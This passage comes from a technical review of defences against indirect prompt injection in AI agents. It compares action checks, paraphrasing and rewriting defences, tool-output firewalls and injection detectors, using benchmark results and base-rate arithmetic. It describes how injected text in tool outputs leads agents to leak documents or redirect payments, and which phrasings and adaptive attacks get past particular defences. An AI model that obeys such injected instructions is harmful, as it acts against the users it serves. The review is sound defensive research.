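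The ASB benchmark presents its attacks in five different templates, so its results allow a rough test of whether action checks are insensitive to wording. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 24.5% to 35.3% across templates. With MELON it ranged only from 4.0% to 4.2%, and with Task Shield from 0.2% to 0.4%, as expected if wording has little effect on these checks. With AlignmentCheck, however, it ranged from 6.0% to 18.3%, so a language model that judges actions can still be influenced by the attacker's phrasing. The templates are standard ones, so these results do not test fluent rewording.

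### Cases that are hard to judge from the action

The check is most useful when the injected action has nothing to do with the user's task. Four kinds of case are more difficult.

An attacker may need to change only one argument of a legitimate call. In an AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to refund a friend $10. IsolateGPT, another defence that Ji and colleagues tested, draws up a plan of permitted tools before the agent reads any outside data. The plan included a payment, so IsolateGPT allowed a $100 payment to the attacker's account. A checker that compares the arguments with the request could have detected the wrong amount. Jia and colleagues' definition likewise rules out an email to Bob when the user asked for one to Alice.

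Comparing a tool call's arguments with the user's request doesn't help if the request left them open. In another task, the user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment accordingly. The notice contained an attacker's account number, and the agent sent the payment there. The request included no account number to compare it with. Ji and colleagues recommend tracking the source of each argument so that a program can verify those that come from untrusted text.

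An injection can also present its action as a step in the user's task. In one ASB case, the user asked for a comparison of investment portfolios, and the injected agent tried to create an account. AlignmentCheck approved the action. Its output described the account as not directly related to the request, but as something that might give access to useful data. Agents often do need to take indirect steps, so a stricter checker would also block some legitimate ones.

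Attackers can vary the action as well as the wording. Someone who wants the budget document could try to get the agent to email it, share it or copy it into a file that outsiders can open. When Ji and colleagues changed AgentDojo's attacks to pursue the same goals with tools closer to the user's task, the success rate against AlignmentCheck rose from 0.8% to 3.4%. The comparison is approximate because a language model scored the changed attacks, whereas AgentDojo normally uses program code. The rate is still low, but the result weakens the claim that an attacker has only a few actions to choose from.

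In the third kind of case, the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a document. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete a to-do list, which includes paying the electricity bill. Their definition allows the payment because, given the history, it contributes to the user's request. But an item added to the list by an outsider would contribute in the same way. MELON would probably make the opposite mistake and flag the genuine payment, because the list alone could prompt it. RETA's second condition, read literally, would also rule out the payment. The program can't tell from the action who wrote the item, so it needs to know where the item came from or ask the user.

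Some harm involves no tool call. In another of Jia and colleagues' examples, the user asks how to make one dish on a menu, and text in the menu's footer gets the assistant to describe every dish and its costs. Task Shield can catch this because it also checks the agent's written answers, but MELON has no tool calls to compare. Even Task Shield would struggle with a false statement in an otherwise ordinary summary, because the user requested a summary. Ji and colleagues measure attack success only by tool calls, so their low rates don't measure this kind of harm.

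### Six causes of failure

Two of the researchers independently reviewed the logs of every attack that got past a defence in Ji and colleagues' tests. They identified six causes:

- The defence permits a tool that seems suited to the task but serves the attacker.
- It permits the right tool without sufficiently controlling the arguments.
- Untrusted text reaches a part of the system that the design was supposed to isolate, for example through an error message.
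- A language model that checks text or actions makes a wrong judgement.
- The security rules do not cover the case.
- A model trained to resist injections in one setting fails to do so in another.

Many of the failures of Task Shield and MELON come from wrong judgements. Ji and colleagues raised the attack success rate against Task Shield from 2.1% to 5.4% by using text aimed at both the checker and the agent.

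A program can avoid this problem by checking calls against fixed rules, without a language model. Progent does this, and when people wrote the rules, it allowed no successful attacks on AgentDojo or ASB and added almost no time or tokens. But those rules drew on considerable knowledge of the benchmarks, and the agent completed 72.2% of tasks, compared with 80.4% without a defence. When a language model wrote the rules, the agent completed 77.3% of tasks, but 2.7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 6.3% on ASB. In one failure, the rules allowed the agent to pay a bill but did not restrict who could receive the money.

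## Paraphrasing untrusted text before the agent reads it

A paraphrasing defence rewrites each tool output before the agent reads it, whereas checks on tool calls let the agent read the untrusted text and then limit what it can do in response. The defence doesn't label anything as injected, so it has no false-positive rate in the usual sense. Its errors appear as tasks that fail because the rewriting removed or changed something the agent needed.

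### A defence first used against jailbreaks

In 2023, Jain and colleagues used paraphrasing against jailbreaks that combine a plain request for harmful material with a machine-optimised string. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that a paraphraser can restate the request, because it has a meaning, but won't accurately reproduce the string, which looks like nonsense. The target model then receives a harmful request in ordinary words, which its safety measures will probably catch.

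Only the first half of this reasoning applies to injections. Paraphrasing should still break a string that works only in its exact form, but the request that remains may be too ordinary for a safety-trained model to refuse.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2024), by some of the researchers who later built DataSentinel, tested paraphrasing as a defence against injections. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which followed the same method, explains that a paraphrase might disrupt the order of an injection's special characters, its instruction to drop the task, and its made-up reply. Special characters can imitate the boundary between a tool output and a new message, and a made-up reply can suggest that the agent has already finished the user's task. Both depend on layout, which tends to be lost when a paraphraser writes continuous prose.

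The paraphraser can also fail to return a paraphrase at all. In *From Insight to Exploit*, GPT-4o consistently answered the recommended prompt with only a remark about its training cut-off, and the method didn't work until the researchers wrote a new system prompt. An agent that received such a reply in place of a calendar record would have lost the whole record.

### Faithful and loose paraphrases of the event record

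Suppose the event record in the meeting example also contains an event identifier and a room number.

A faithful paraphrase might report that the meeting is on Thursday at two in room 4.12, that the agenda covers the launch plan, and that guests should send the budget document to the given address before the meeting. This removes the outsider's phrasing and any false delimiters, but the agent can still find out which document to share and with whom, and so do what the outsider wanted. Reported speech might make the request look less like an order, but an agent trained to be helpful could act on it anyway.

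A loose paraphrase might say only that the team will meet on Thursday to discuss the launch. This omits the request, along with the room number and the event identifier that the agent needs to change the time. Paraphrasing can also make names, account numbers and program code useless by changing them slightly.

The user's task may also depend on more details than the attacker's does. Suppose each detail independently has a 98% chance of surviving paraphrasing. A user's task that needs ten details would keep all of them 82% of the time, while an attacker's request that needs only a document name and an address would keep both 96% of the time. A looser paraphrase can therefore damage the user's task more than it damages the attack.

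A defender can reduce the damage by copying structured fields, such as the event identifier, unchanged and paraphrasing only the free text. But people also put dial-in codes, links and room changes in the description, and a paraphraser that preserves those would probably preserve the outsider's address too. To keep the useful details and drop the address, it would need access to the user's request.

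### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google published the most detailed test of the defence in May 2025. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash in a scenario close to the meeting example. The user mentions a passport number and later asks the model to summarise a meeting invitation. The attack succeeds if the model calls the calendar tool and writes the number into the event description, where the attacker can read it.

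The researchers generated injections with three automated methods. Actor-Critic and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) produce natural language, while Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request. Each method produced several injections, and they reported the success rate of the best one on conversations they had not used to develop it.

| Attack method | No defence | Paraphrasing, attack developed without it | Paraphrasing, attack adapted to it |
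|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

The middle column mostly fits the original reasoning. Paraphrasing helped most against Beam Search, which relies on a string that a paraphrase does not preserve, and much less against the two methods that write fluent text. More than three-quarters of TAP's attempts still worked after another model had rewritten the text, although Shi and colleagues had expected small changes in phrasing to stop many injections.

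Two of the methods did worse when they could adapt to the defence. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave these methods a poor signal to optimise but was no more robust to the best possible attack. A paraphraser could well have this effect, because it may rewrite the same injection differently on each attempt, making it hard to tell whether a change helped. The lower rates are not evidence of safety, since an attacker can develop some injections against the defended model and others against the undefended one, then use whichever works best. On that basis, the rates to plan for are 53.0%, 17.6% and 95.2%.

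TAP found its best adapted injection with 1,080 queries to the model. Shi and colleagues estimate that a highly successful attack on the undefended model cost less than $10, so the number of queries is unlikely to deter anyone. Of the eight defences they tested, only one did worse than paraphrasing against adapted TAP attacks. The best defence, which compares the proposed tool call with the user's request and never reads the tool output, kept the success rate to 3.0%.

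Paraphrasing had worked much better in the same team's earlier tests, which used injections that were not adapted to the defence. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, with injections in an email, paraphrasing reduced Actor-Critic's success rate from 97.6% to 1%, Beam Search's from 84.4% to zero and TAP's from 82.4% to 40%. The results on Gemini 1.5 Pro were similar. Shi and colleagues say paraphrasing reduced the rates close to zero across all attacks, which does not fit their own figures for TAP.

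The difference between the two versions of Gemini is hard to interpret because the later test used a calendar instead of email. A possible explanation is that more capable models are better at recovering a request from a paraphrase. Shi and colleagues found more generally that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. Whatever the reason, a team that tested paraphrasing on Gemini 1.5 and kept it for Gemini 2.0 would have been far too confident in it.

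Shi and colleagues found no loss of usefulness from paraphrasing, but their test was easy. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise 1,000 spam emails under ten prompts, and an automatic grader gave the summaries an average score of 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. Summarising is already a kind of paraphrasing, so paraphrasing the emails first should do little harm. They acknowledge that text with many details could suffer much more and that their data might not include such cases. The test also did not require the agent to copy an identifier into a tool call.

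Paraphrasing also delays the agent, which can't read the text until the paraphraser finishes. A classifier, by contrast, can run while the agent works on its response, and the program can discard the response if the classifier flags the text. A smaller paraphrasing model would be faster, but Shi and colleagues warn that it might miss more of the details.

The paraphraser may also refuse to process text it classifies as harmful. This refusal works as an extra filter against attacks, but if the text is harmless, the agent loses information because the paraphraser is stricter than the agent.

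### Rewriting instructions out of the text

A general paraphraser is meant to preserve meaning, including that of the injected request. Some newer defences change the rewriter's task. In *Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense*, Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tell it to leave no instructions in the text. Their method, Soft Instruction Control (SIC), processes a tool output as follows.

1. The program adds a harmless control instruction to the end of the text, such as an order to clean the windows.
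2. A language model rewrites the text. Depending on the version, it replaces each instruction with a placeholder, deletes it, or rephrases it as a statement.
3. The program looks for the control instruction. If it has survived unchanged, something in the text may have stopped the model from rewriting, and the program halts the agent.
4. A further model call checks the rewritten text for remaining instructions. The program halts the agent if the check finds any.
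5. Otherwise the program removes the placeholders and gives the agent the result.

The control instruction triggers an alarm if it survives the rewriting, unlike the secret string in known-answer detection, which triggers one if it is missing from the output. An injection that tells the rewriter to leave everything unchanged is likely to preserve the control instruction too, and so trigger the alarm.

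Walter and colleagues introduce SIC as a loop that repeats until the text is clean or the loop reaches a limit. But the version they specify makes a fixed number of passes, so that an attacker cannot influence how many there are, and their main test used only one. With extra passes, the agent generally completed fewer tasks.

On AgentDojo, SIC reduced the success rate of the static attacks to zero with all four agent models. But with no attack, the GPT-4o agent completed only 55.7% of its tasks with SIC, compared with 79.4% with Meta's Prompt Guard. Undefended GPT-4o has completed between 69% and 83% in other researchers' tests. Walter and colleagues call the loss of usefulness minor, but it seems larger than that. Under attack, the agent completed about 51% of tasks with SIC, the highest rate among the five defences they compared.

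Much of the loss comes from rewriting harmless text that sounds like an instruction. The rewriter removes phrases such as "please note that", and some agents failed a task when it changed a request to pay an amount into a statement that payment could be made. In the meeting example, SIC would probably remove both the outsider's request and a genuine reminder to get the room owner's permission, because the rewriter looks for instructions without comparing them to what the user wants.

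Of the three versions, rephrasing instructions as statements was the closest to ordinary paraphrasing and the least useful. Sometimes the statement still sounded enough like an instruction to set off the final check, and sometimes the rewriter obscured what the user's task required. Replacing instructions with placeholders kept the agent most useful under attack.

Walter and colleagues also tested SIC against an adaptive attacker who knew the whole system and developed a separate injection for each case. This attacker succeeded in 15% of cases, compared with 75% against the undefended agent. Most of the successful injections described a procedure, a policy or a technical fault instead of giving an order, and the agent inferred the next action itself. Such text contains no instructions for a rewriter to remove. The rephrasing version may even turn an order into this kind of statement.

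### Passing on only the fields the agent needs

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, design their defense around what the agent needs instead of what an attacker might write. They observe that tools usually return more data than a task requires, and that the useful parts tend to have a predictable form, such as a date or an email address. Their method has two modules, and the first works in three steps.

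1. When the agent decides to call a tool, the program asks a language model which data it expects to get back, in what format and within what limits.
2. After the tool runs, the model extracts only those items from the output and writes "None" for any it cannot find.
3. The agent receives the extracted items and never sees the original output.

To move the meeting, the agent might expect an event identifier, a start time, an end time and a guest list. The event description isn't one of these fields, so the outsider's request doesn't reach the agent, whatever its wording. The model also chooses the fields before the calendar returns anything, so the text in the event record doesn't influence the choice.

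This protection disappears when the user wants the free text itself. For example, the agent needs the description to tell the user what the meeting is about. In such cases, the second module gives the text to a language model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the program names the tool and asks the model to remove the words that triggered the call.

Yu and colleagues tested both modules on AgentDojo with three open models. The table gives the success rates for the strongest of the three static attacks.

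| | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defence | 26.5% | 22.2% | 29.8% |
| Attack success rate, extraction only | 4.5% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Attack success rate, extraction and trigger check | 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | 61.9% | 49.5% | 83.5% |
| Tasks completed without an attack, extraction only | 54.6% | 38.1% | 63.9% |
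| Tasks completed without an attack, both modules | 48.5% | 28.9% | 45.4% |

With both modules, Qwen3-32B completed little more than half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Yu and colleagues found that this model often mistook ordinary data for the trigger of a tool call and removed information it needed. The trigger check alone cut the share of tasks it completed from 83.5% to 42.3%.

Extraction alone looks like the better compromise for Qwen3-32B, especially when the extracting model is also given the conversation so far. With the conversation included, Qwen3-32B completed 72.2% of tasks, and the strongest attack succeeded 1.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did worse with the conversation included, completing 25.8% of tasks, perhaps because the extra text confused it.

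The method does not stop an attacker from supplying a false value in the right format. In Yu and colleagues' example, the agent looks up a doctor's email address to send a payment, and the injected text gives the attacker's address instead. The agent asked for an email address and this is a valid one, so extraction passes it on. The outsider's suggestion of a 6 a.m. meeting would get through too. AgentDojo mainly tests whether an attacker can cause an unauthorised tool call, so the low success rates in the table are weak evidence that the method stops false values.

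The published prompts also rely on the language model to apply the format rules. That model reads the original tool output, so an attacker could try to influence what it extracts. Ordinary code could check that a date field contains only a date, which would at least prevent a long passage of text from reaching the agent through that field. Yu and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

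### Tool-output firewalls

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a simpler approach than extraction, which requires the model to predict what it will need. The paper's Sanitizer, also called a tool-output firewall, is a language model that receives the user's request and the tool output. It rewrites the whole output in the same format, leaving out any text meant to make the agent do something unrelated to the request. PromptArmor, by contrast, deletes a passage from the original.

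In the meeting example, the Sanitizer should return the event record with its identifier, time, room and agenda, but without the request to share the budget document. It could also keep the reminder about the room owner's permission, because that relates to moving the meeting. SIC would probably remove this reminder.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer reduced the success rate of a well-known static attack from 57.7% to zero. Task completion under attack rose from 50.0% to 69.2% because the agent could continue with the cleaned output. Without an attack, task completion fell from 83.0% to 74.1% in the paper's main comparison, or to 67.7% in its breakdown by environment. The paper does not appear to explain the discrepancy. The largest drop in the breakdown was in the Slack environment, from 92.1% to 60.3%.

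Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent completed less often with the Sanitizer in at least two of three runs. They attributed seven of these declines to mistakes the agent made despite having the information it needed, and two to the Sanitizer removing necessary content. But if the agent made these mistakes more often with rewritten outputs, the rewriting may still have contributed, for example by changing how the information was arranged.

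They also report that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and raised no false alarms. But task completion fell by 9 to 15 percentage points, so the false-positive rate is a poor measure of a rewriting defence. It counts harmless outputs that the model labelled as unsafe, but it can miss outputs that the model treated as safe and copied imperfectly.

The Sanitizer was less effective against requests that looked harmless. It reduced the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 68.8% to 16.3%, and many of the remaining attacks involved tools that did nothing obviously wrong. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that this benchmark exaggerates the danger because it adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent chose them. When they removed this step, the success rate against an undefended agent fell to 9.3%.

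A harder test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks started with a standard attack. If that failed, it moved on to seven templates that disguised the injection as trustworthy background information, and finally to a language model that revised the injection up to ten times using feedback from the defence. Across all three stages, attacks succeeded in 30.0% of cases against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. Most of the attacks that got past PromptArmor used the seven templates, which succeeded in another 64.0% of cases against it and 12.5% against the Sanitizer.

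Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it regenerates the output and so depends less on recognising the form of an attack. This is plausible, because a model has to identify a passage as an injection before deleting it, whereas a model that writes a new version can leave something out just because it seems irrelevant. But the test doesn't isolate this effect, because the two defences also use different prompts, and the Sanitizer's includes the user's request. The test also covers only one environment, and the same researchers designed both the test and the defence that did best.

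Because it regenerates every tool output, the Sanitizer used 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, and it uses more as the tools return longer documents. The model also risks introducing errors because it has to reproduce every identifier and amount exactly. PromptArmor avoids this risk for most of the text.

### Running a detector on the paraphrase

A defender who already paraphrases untrusted text could also run the detector on the paraphrase. An attacker can revise the original text until it gets past the detector, but has much less control over the paraphraser's wording. Paraphrasing might also turn an unusual rewording into a plain request like those the detector was trained on.

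Paraphrasing might instead remove the features that the detector relies on, such as override phrases or odd formatting, while leaving a request that the agent can still follow. A small experiment in the related field of detecting AI-written text, reported in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), suggests this could happen. The researchers made five paraphrases of each of 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents, then scored the paraphrases in place of the originals. The AUC of one leading detector fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and from 0.96 to 0.77 on documents that an attacker had already reworded.

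In that experiment, the paraphraser replaced the style that revealed who had written the text. A faithful paraphrase keeps the content, including any injected request, so a detector that compares tasks might lose little accuracy. A classifier that has learned trigger words would probably lose more, though further training might help. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes using a language model to create suitable examples by rewriting the injected part of a document in various styles while keeping the attacker's goal. These examples are meant to prepare a detector for attackers who reword their injections, but they might also prepare it for a defender's paraphrases.

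No published test appears to run the same injection detector on the original text, on a paraphrase and on both. SIC comes closest, since its final check reads the rewritten text. When Walter and colleagues attacked that check on its own, without splitting the text into parts, they got past it in 99% of synthetic cases, but many of those injections no longer worked as instructions after rewriting. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack succeeded in only 4 of 144 cases (2.8%). This suggests that the rewriting provides much of the protection, but it doesn't show whether the check is more accurate on rewritten text than on the original. PromptSleuth also paraphrases drastically, by writing short task summaries, but comparing it with other detectors doesn't show how much the summaries help.

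A fair test would compare checking both the original and the paraphrase with a single check set to the same false-positive rate. Adding a second check would catch more injections almost automatically, but it can also raise more false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts in each version, and the program raises an alarm if either version is flagged. The combined false-positive rate would be between 1%, if the errors always coincide, and 2%, if they never do.

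## False alarms and detection rates on an agent's own tool outputs

A detector can raise a false alarm on any harmless tool output, and almost all the outputs an agent reads are harmless. Suppose a detector has a 1% false-positive rate and a harmless task involves 20 tool outputs. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If the program drops flagged outputs or stops the task, nearly one in five such tasks could fail without any attack.

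### When most alarms are false

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the detection rate *d*, the false-positive rate *f* and the base rate π, which is the share of outputs that contain an injection:

correct alarms / all alarms = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose one tool output in 10,000 contains an injection, and the detector has an 80% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million outputs, 100 contain injections, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. Of its 10,079 alarms, 80 (about 0.8%) are correct.

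A higher detection rate would barely help. Even if the detector caught all 100 injections, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise that share to 44%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that when break-ins are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make many alarms false. He imagined a site that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. If software searching those logs had a 70% detection rate and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 58% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if only a small share were real. With an agent, false alarms can do damage even if nobody reads them, because the program may automatically discard text the user needs.

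The base rate varies widely between sources of text. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. At that base rate, only about one in 1,550 of the example detector's alarms would be correct. The true rate is probably higher, because a phrase search misses most reworded injections. Attackers may also prefer pages that agents are likely to visit, so a random sample of the web may understate how often an agent encounters injections.

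Only 43% of the phrase matches in that crawl were real injections, as the phrases also appear in tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. In Google's own web scan in 2026, research papers, educational posts and security articles also caused an overwhelming number of false alarms. An agent that helps with security research would read many such pages.

Injections are far more common in résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden injections in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. At that base rate, 45% of the example detector's alarms would be correct.

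Zhang and colleagues also ran three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 of the résumés, 100 of which contained injections. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100, but it flagged nearly every résumé, so only 0.9% of its alarms were correct. The version of Prompt Guard they tested caught five injections with six false alarms, and PromptArmor caught seven with five false alarms. More than 90% of the injections in the wider collection contain no instruction, only hidden text such as a list of skills. In plain text, a hidden list of skills looks the same as an honest one, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detectors catch requests such as the one for the budget document.

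### PromptShield's case for low false-positive rates

Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, argue that the base rate of attacks should determine how researchers test detectors. A language model provider might screen everything its customers send, including ordinary chat. Chat users have little reason to attack themselves, so almost every alarm on their messages would be false. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

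One study measured detection at false-positive rates of 1% and below, using about 24,000 texts that included chat messages, tasks with accompanying data, and injections made mostly from standard templates. At its default threshold of 0.5, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the injections at a 2.9% false-positive rate. Reducing false alarms to about 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which lowered detection to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at the same false-positive rate on its own data.

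Jacob and colleagues also trained a detector, likewise called PromptShield, in several sizes. The table gives detection rates at four false-positive rates.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, 184 million parameters | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
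| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

Prompt Guard has a higher AUC than PIGuard but catches fewer injections at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUC covers every threshold, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be practical. The larger PromptShield model has an almost perfect AUC, yet it misses about a third of injections at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

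The results at the strictest setting are uncertain. Even if all 24,000 texts were harmless, a 0.05% false-positive rate would allow only 12 false alarms, so a few unusual texts could change the threshold considerably. Jacob and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test data, and write that they should have used separate data. They excluded tool calls, so the table does not show how these detectors perform on the records an agent reads.

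False-positive rates are still hard to find for many products. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's comparison of its own detector with competitors, found that published results include the false-positive rate less often than any other common measure.

### Replaying correct tool calls

Liu measured how well fifteen detectors and two LLM judges detect prompt injections in the outputs of agents' tools at low false-positive rates. This required a large set of tool outputs known to be harmless.

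AgentDojo provides a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its user tasks. For moving a meeting, the sequence might be a calendar search followed by a call that changes the event. Liu ran these sequences without a language model or any injected text and recorded what the tools returned. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks.

Liu put an attack everywhere in the environment that AgentDojo allows one and ran the same calls again. Liu then labeled each output "injected" if it differed from its clean version and "harmless" if it did not.

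Liu first searched each output for the exact attack text. This failed because AgentDojo formats its outputs in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and breaks long text across lines. The search labelled every output with one of the multi-line attacks as harmless, so a detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

Liu repeated the procedure on τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. Its tools return records in JSON, another structured data format. Replaying 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no injected text, so Liu added attacks from InjecAgent to product names, which a marketplace seller could write. This gave 584 injected outputs.

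The third test used emails, tables and code from BIPIA, with 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 injected ones. Liu's main results use only the half of BIPIA's attacks that its developers reserved for testing.

### Results for the fifteen detectors and two judges

Liu counted a harmless task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its tool outputs at the default threshold of 0.5. The detection rates instead use a threshold set separately for each detector and benchmark to give a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows eight of the detectors and both judges. The AgentDojo detection rates come from Liu's main test, which used three attack templates.

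| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless tasks blocked | τ-bench: harmless tasks blocked | AgentDojo: detection at 1% | τ-bench: detection at 1% | BIPIA: detection at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 2.1% | 0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0% | 0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
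| Sheltron | 28.9% | 6.7% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Judge, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 9.0% | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 9.6% | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard caught more BIPIA injections than any other detector but almost none of those in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, however, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in the same test.

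Some of these false alarms are hard to explain from the text. For example, PIGuard gives an injection score of 1.00 to a short message that an AgentDojo banking tool returns to confirm a password change, though the message contains no instruction. The detector gives the same text the same score every time, so every task that needs this message would fail, while other tasks might never be affected. The 18% calculation doesn't account for this because it assumed that errors are random.

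The false-alarm and detection rates in the table are for different thresholds, so a deployment may not achieve both at once. Horizon-Labs blocked no AgentDojo tasks at its default threshold, but its 82.2% detection rate is for a looser threshold that allows a 1% false-positive rate. AgentDojo tasks average 3.5 outputs each, so the looser threshold could block about 3% of harmless tasks.

Liu found that the detectors ranked fairly similarly by false-positive rate on the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. A team can therefore learn something about a detector's false alarms in one agent from its results in another.

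A detector's false alarm rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to its rate on an agent's tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in τ-bench.

Detection rates were much less consistent. The rank correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. At a correlation of 0.01, BIPIA and AgentDojo rank a pair of detectors in the same order only about half the time. None of the three correlations differs significantly from zero, but with fifteen detectors, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation.

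The AgentDojo detection rates also depend on very few harmless texts. Each attack template gives 339 outputs: 144 contain the attack and 195 are identical to the clean versions. The 585 harmless outputs in the main test are therefore the same 195 outputs counted three times. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector can flag only one or two different harmless outputs, so a single unusual score can move the threshold far. The Llama judge's 55.3% detection rate has a 95% confidence interval from 26.6% to 75.2%, which Liu attributes to a few harmless outputs with high scores. PIGuard's low rate is more certain, with an interval from 0% to 4.4%.

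The Llama judge can't have memorised AgentDojo's tasks or attacks, because the model's training data ends six months before the benchmark's release.

### What the training data explains

Liu argues that detectors work best on inputs that resemble their training inputs in form. Liu bases this on a search of the training data for the two detectors whose developers had published enough of it.

PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half in that data, and none from the test half. PIGuard caught 97.9% of the injections when Liu tested it on both halves, and 95.1% on the test half alone. It can therefore recognise new attacks, but these were of the same kind as the attacks it was trained on and were inserted into the same kinds of text.

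InjecAgent allows a more direct comparison because PIGuard's training data includes 53 of the benchmark's 62 attacks, though as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. When Liu put all 62 into τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing the nine it hadn't. Nine attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit from training on the same text, but a large one looks unlikely.

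Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. Liu searched its five training sources that contain planted injections for attacks from BIPIA, AgentDojo and InjecAgent and found none, but the search could find only exact copies, so it would have missed reworded versions.

The form of a detector's training inputs doesn't explain every result. Sheltron caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo injections, even though it was trained on agent inputs. Both sizes of Prompt Guard 2, which Meta trained mostly on prompts and documents, caught more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks with almost no false alarms at the default threshold.

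The wording of the attacks probably explains Prompt Guard 2's results. AgentDojo's templates openly address the model and often tell it to disregard earlier instructions. Meta designed Prompt Guard 2 to find this kind of text. Some of the InjecAgent attacks used on τ-bench also contain an override phrase.

Wolf Defender detected 73.8% of attacks on AgentDojo, but without access to its training data, nobody outside the project can tell how much of that rate is due to prior exposure to the benchmark.

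### Field names, markup and source labels

Some false positives come from how programs format data. Each line of a YAML record starts with a field name, and web pages and software documentation contain tags and links. Text like this is rare in chat prompts, and some classifiers flag it as suspicious.

Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and gave PIGuard only the values. At the default threshold, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. Removing tags and links from software documentation reduced PIGuard's false-positive rate on that documentation from 24.6% to 5.6%.

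Sheltron's source label had the largest effect. When Liu labelled τ-bench's harmless records as "tool result" instead of "other", Sheltron's false-positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A developer who leaves this label on a general setting such as "other" could conclude that the detector is useless.

These changes are easy to make, but they don't solve the problem at a strict threshold. Without field names, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate. With the more specific source label, Sheltron's detection rate at the same false-positive rate fell from 30.3% to 20.1%. The changes lower the scores of many harmless texts, but the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few that still score highest.

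### Injections that ask for an unrelated task

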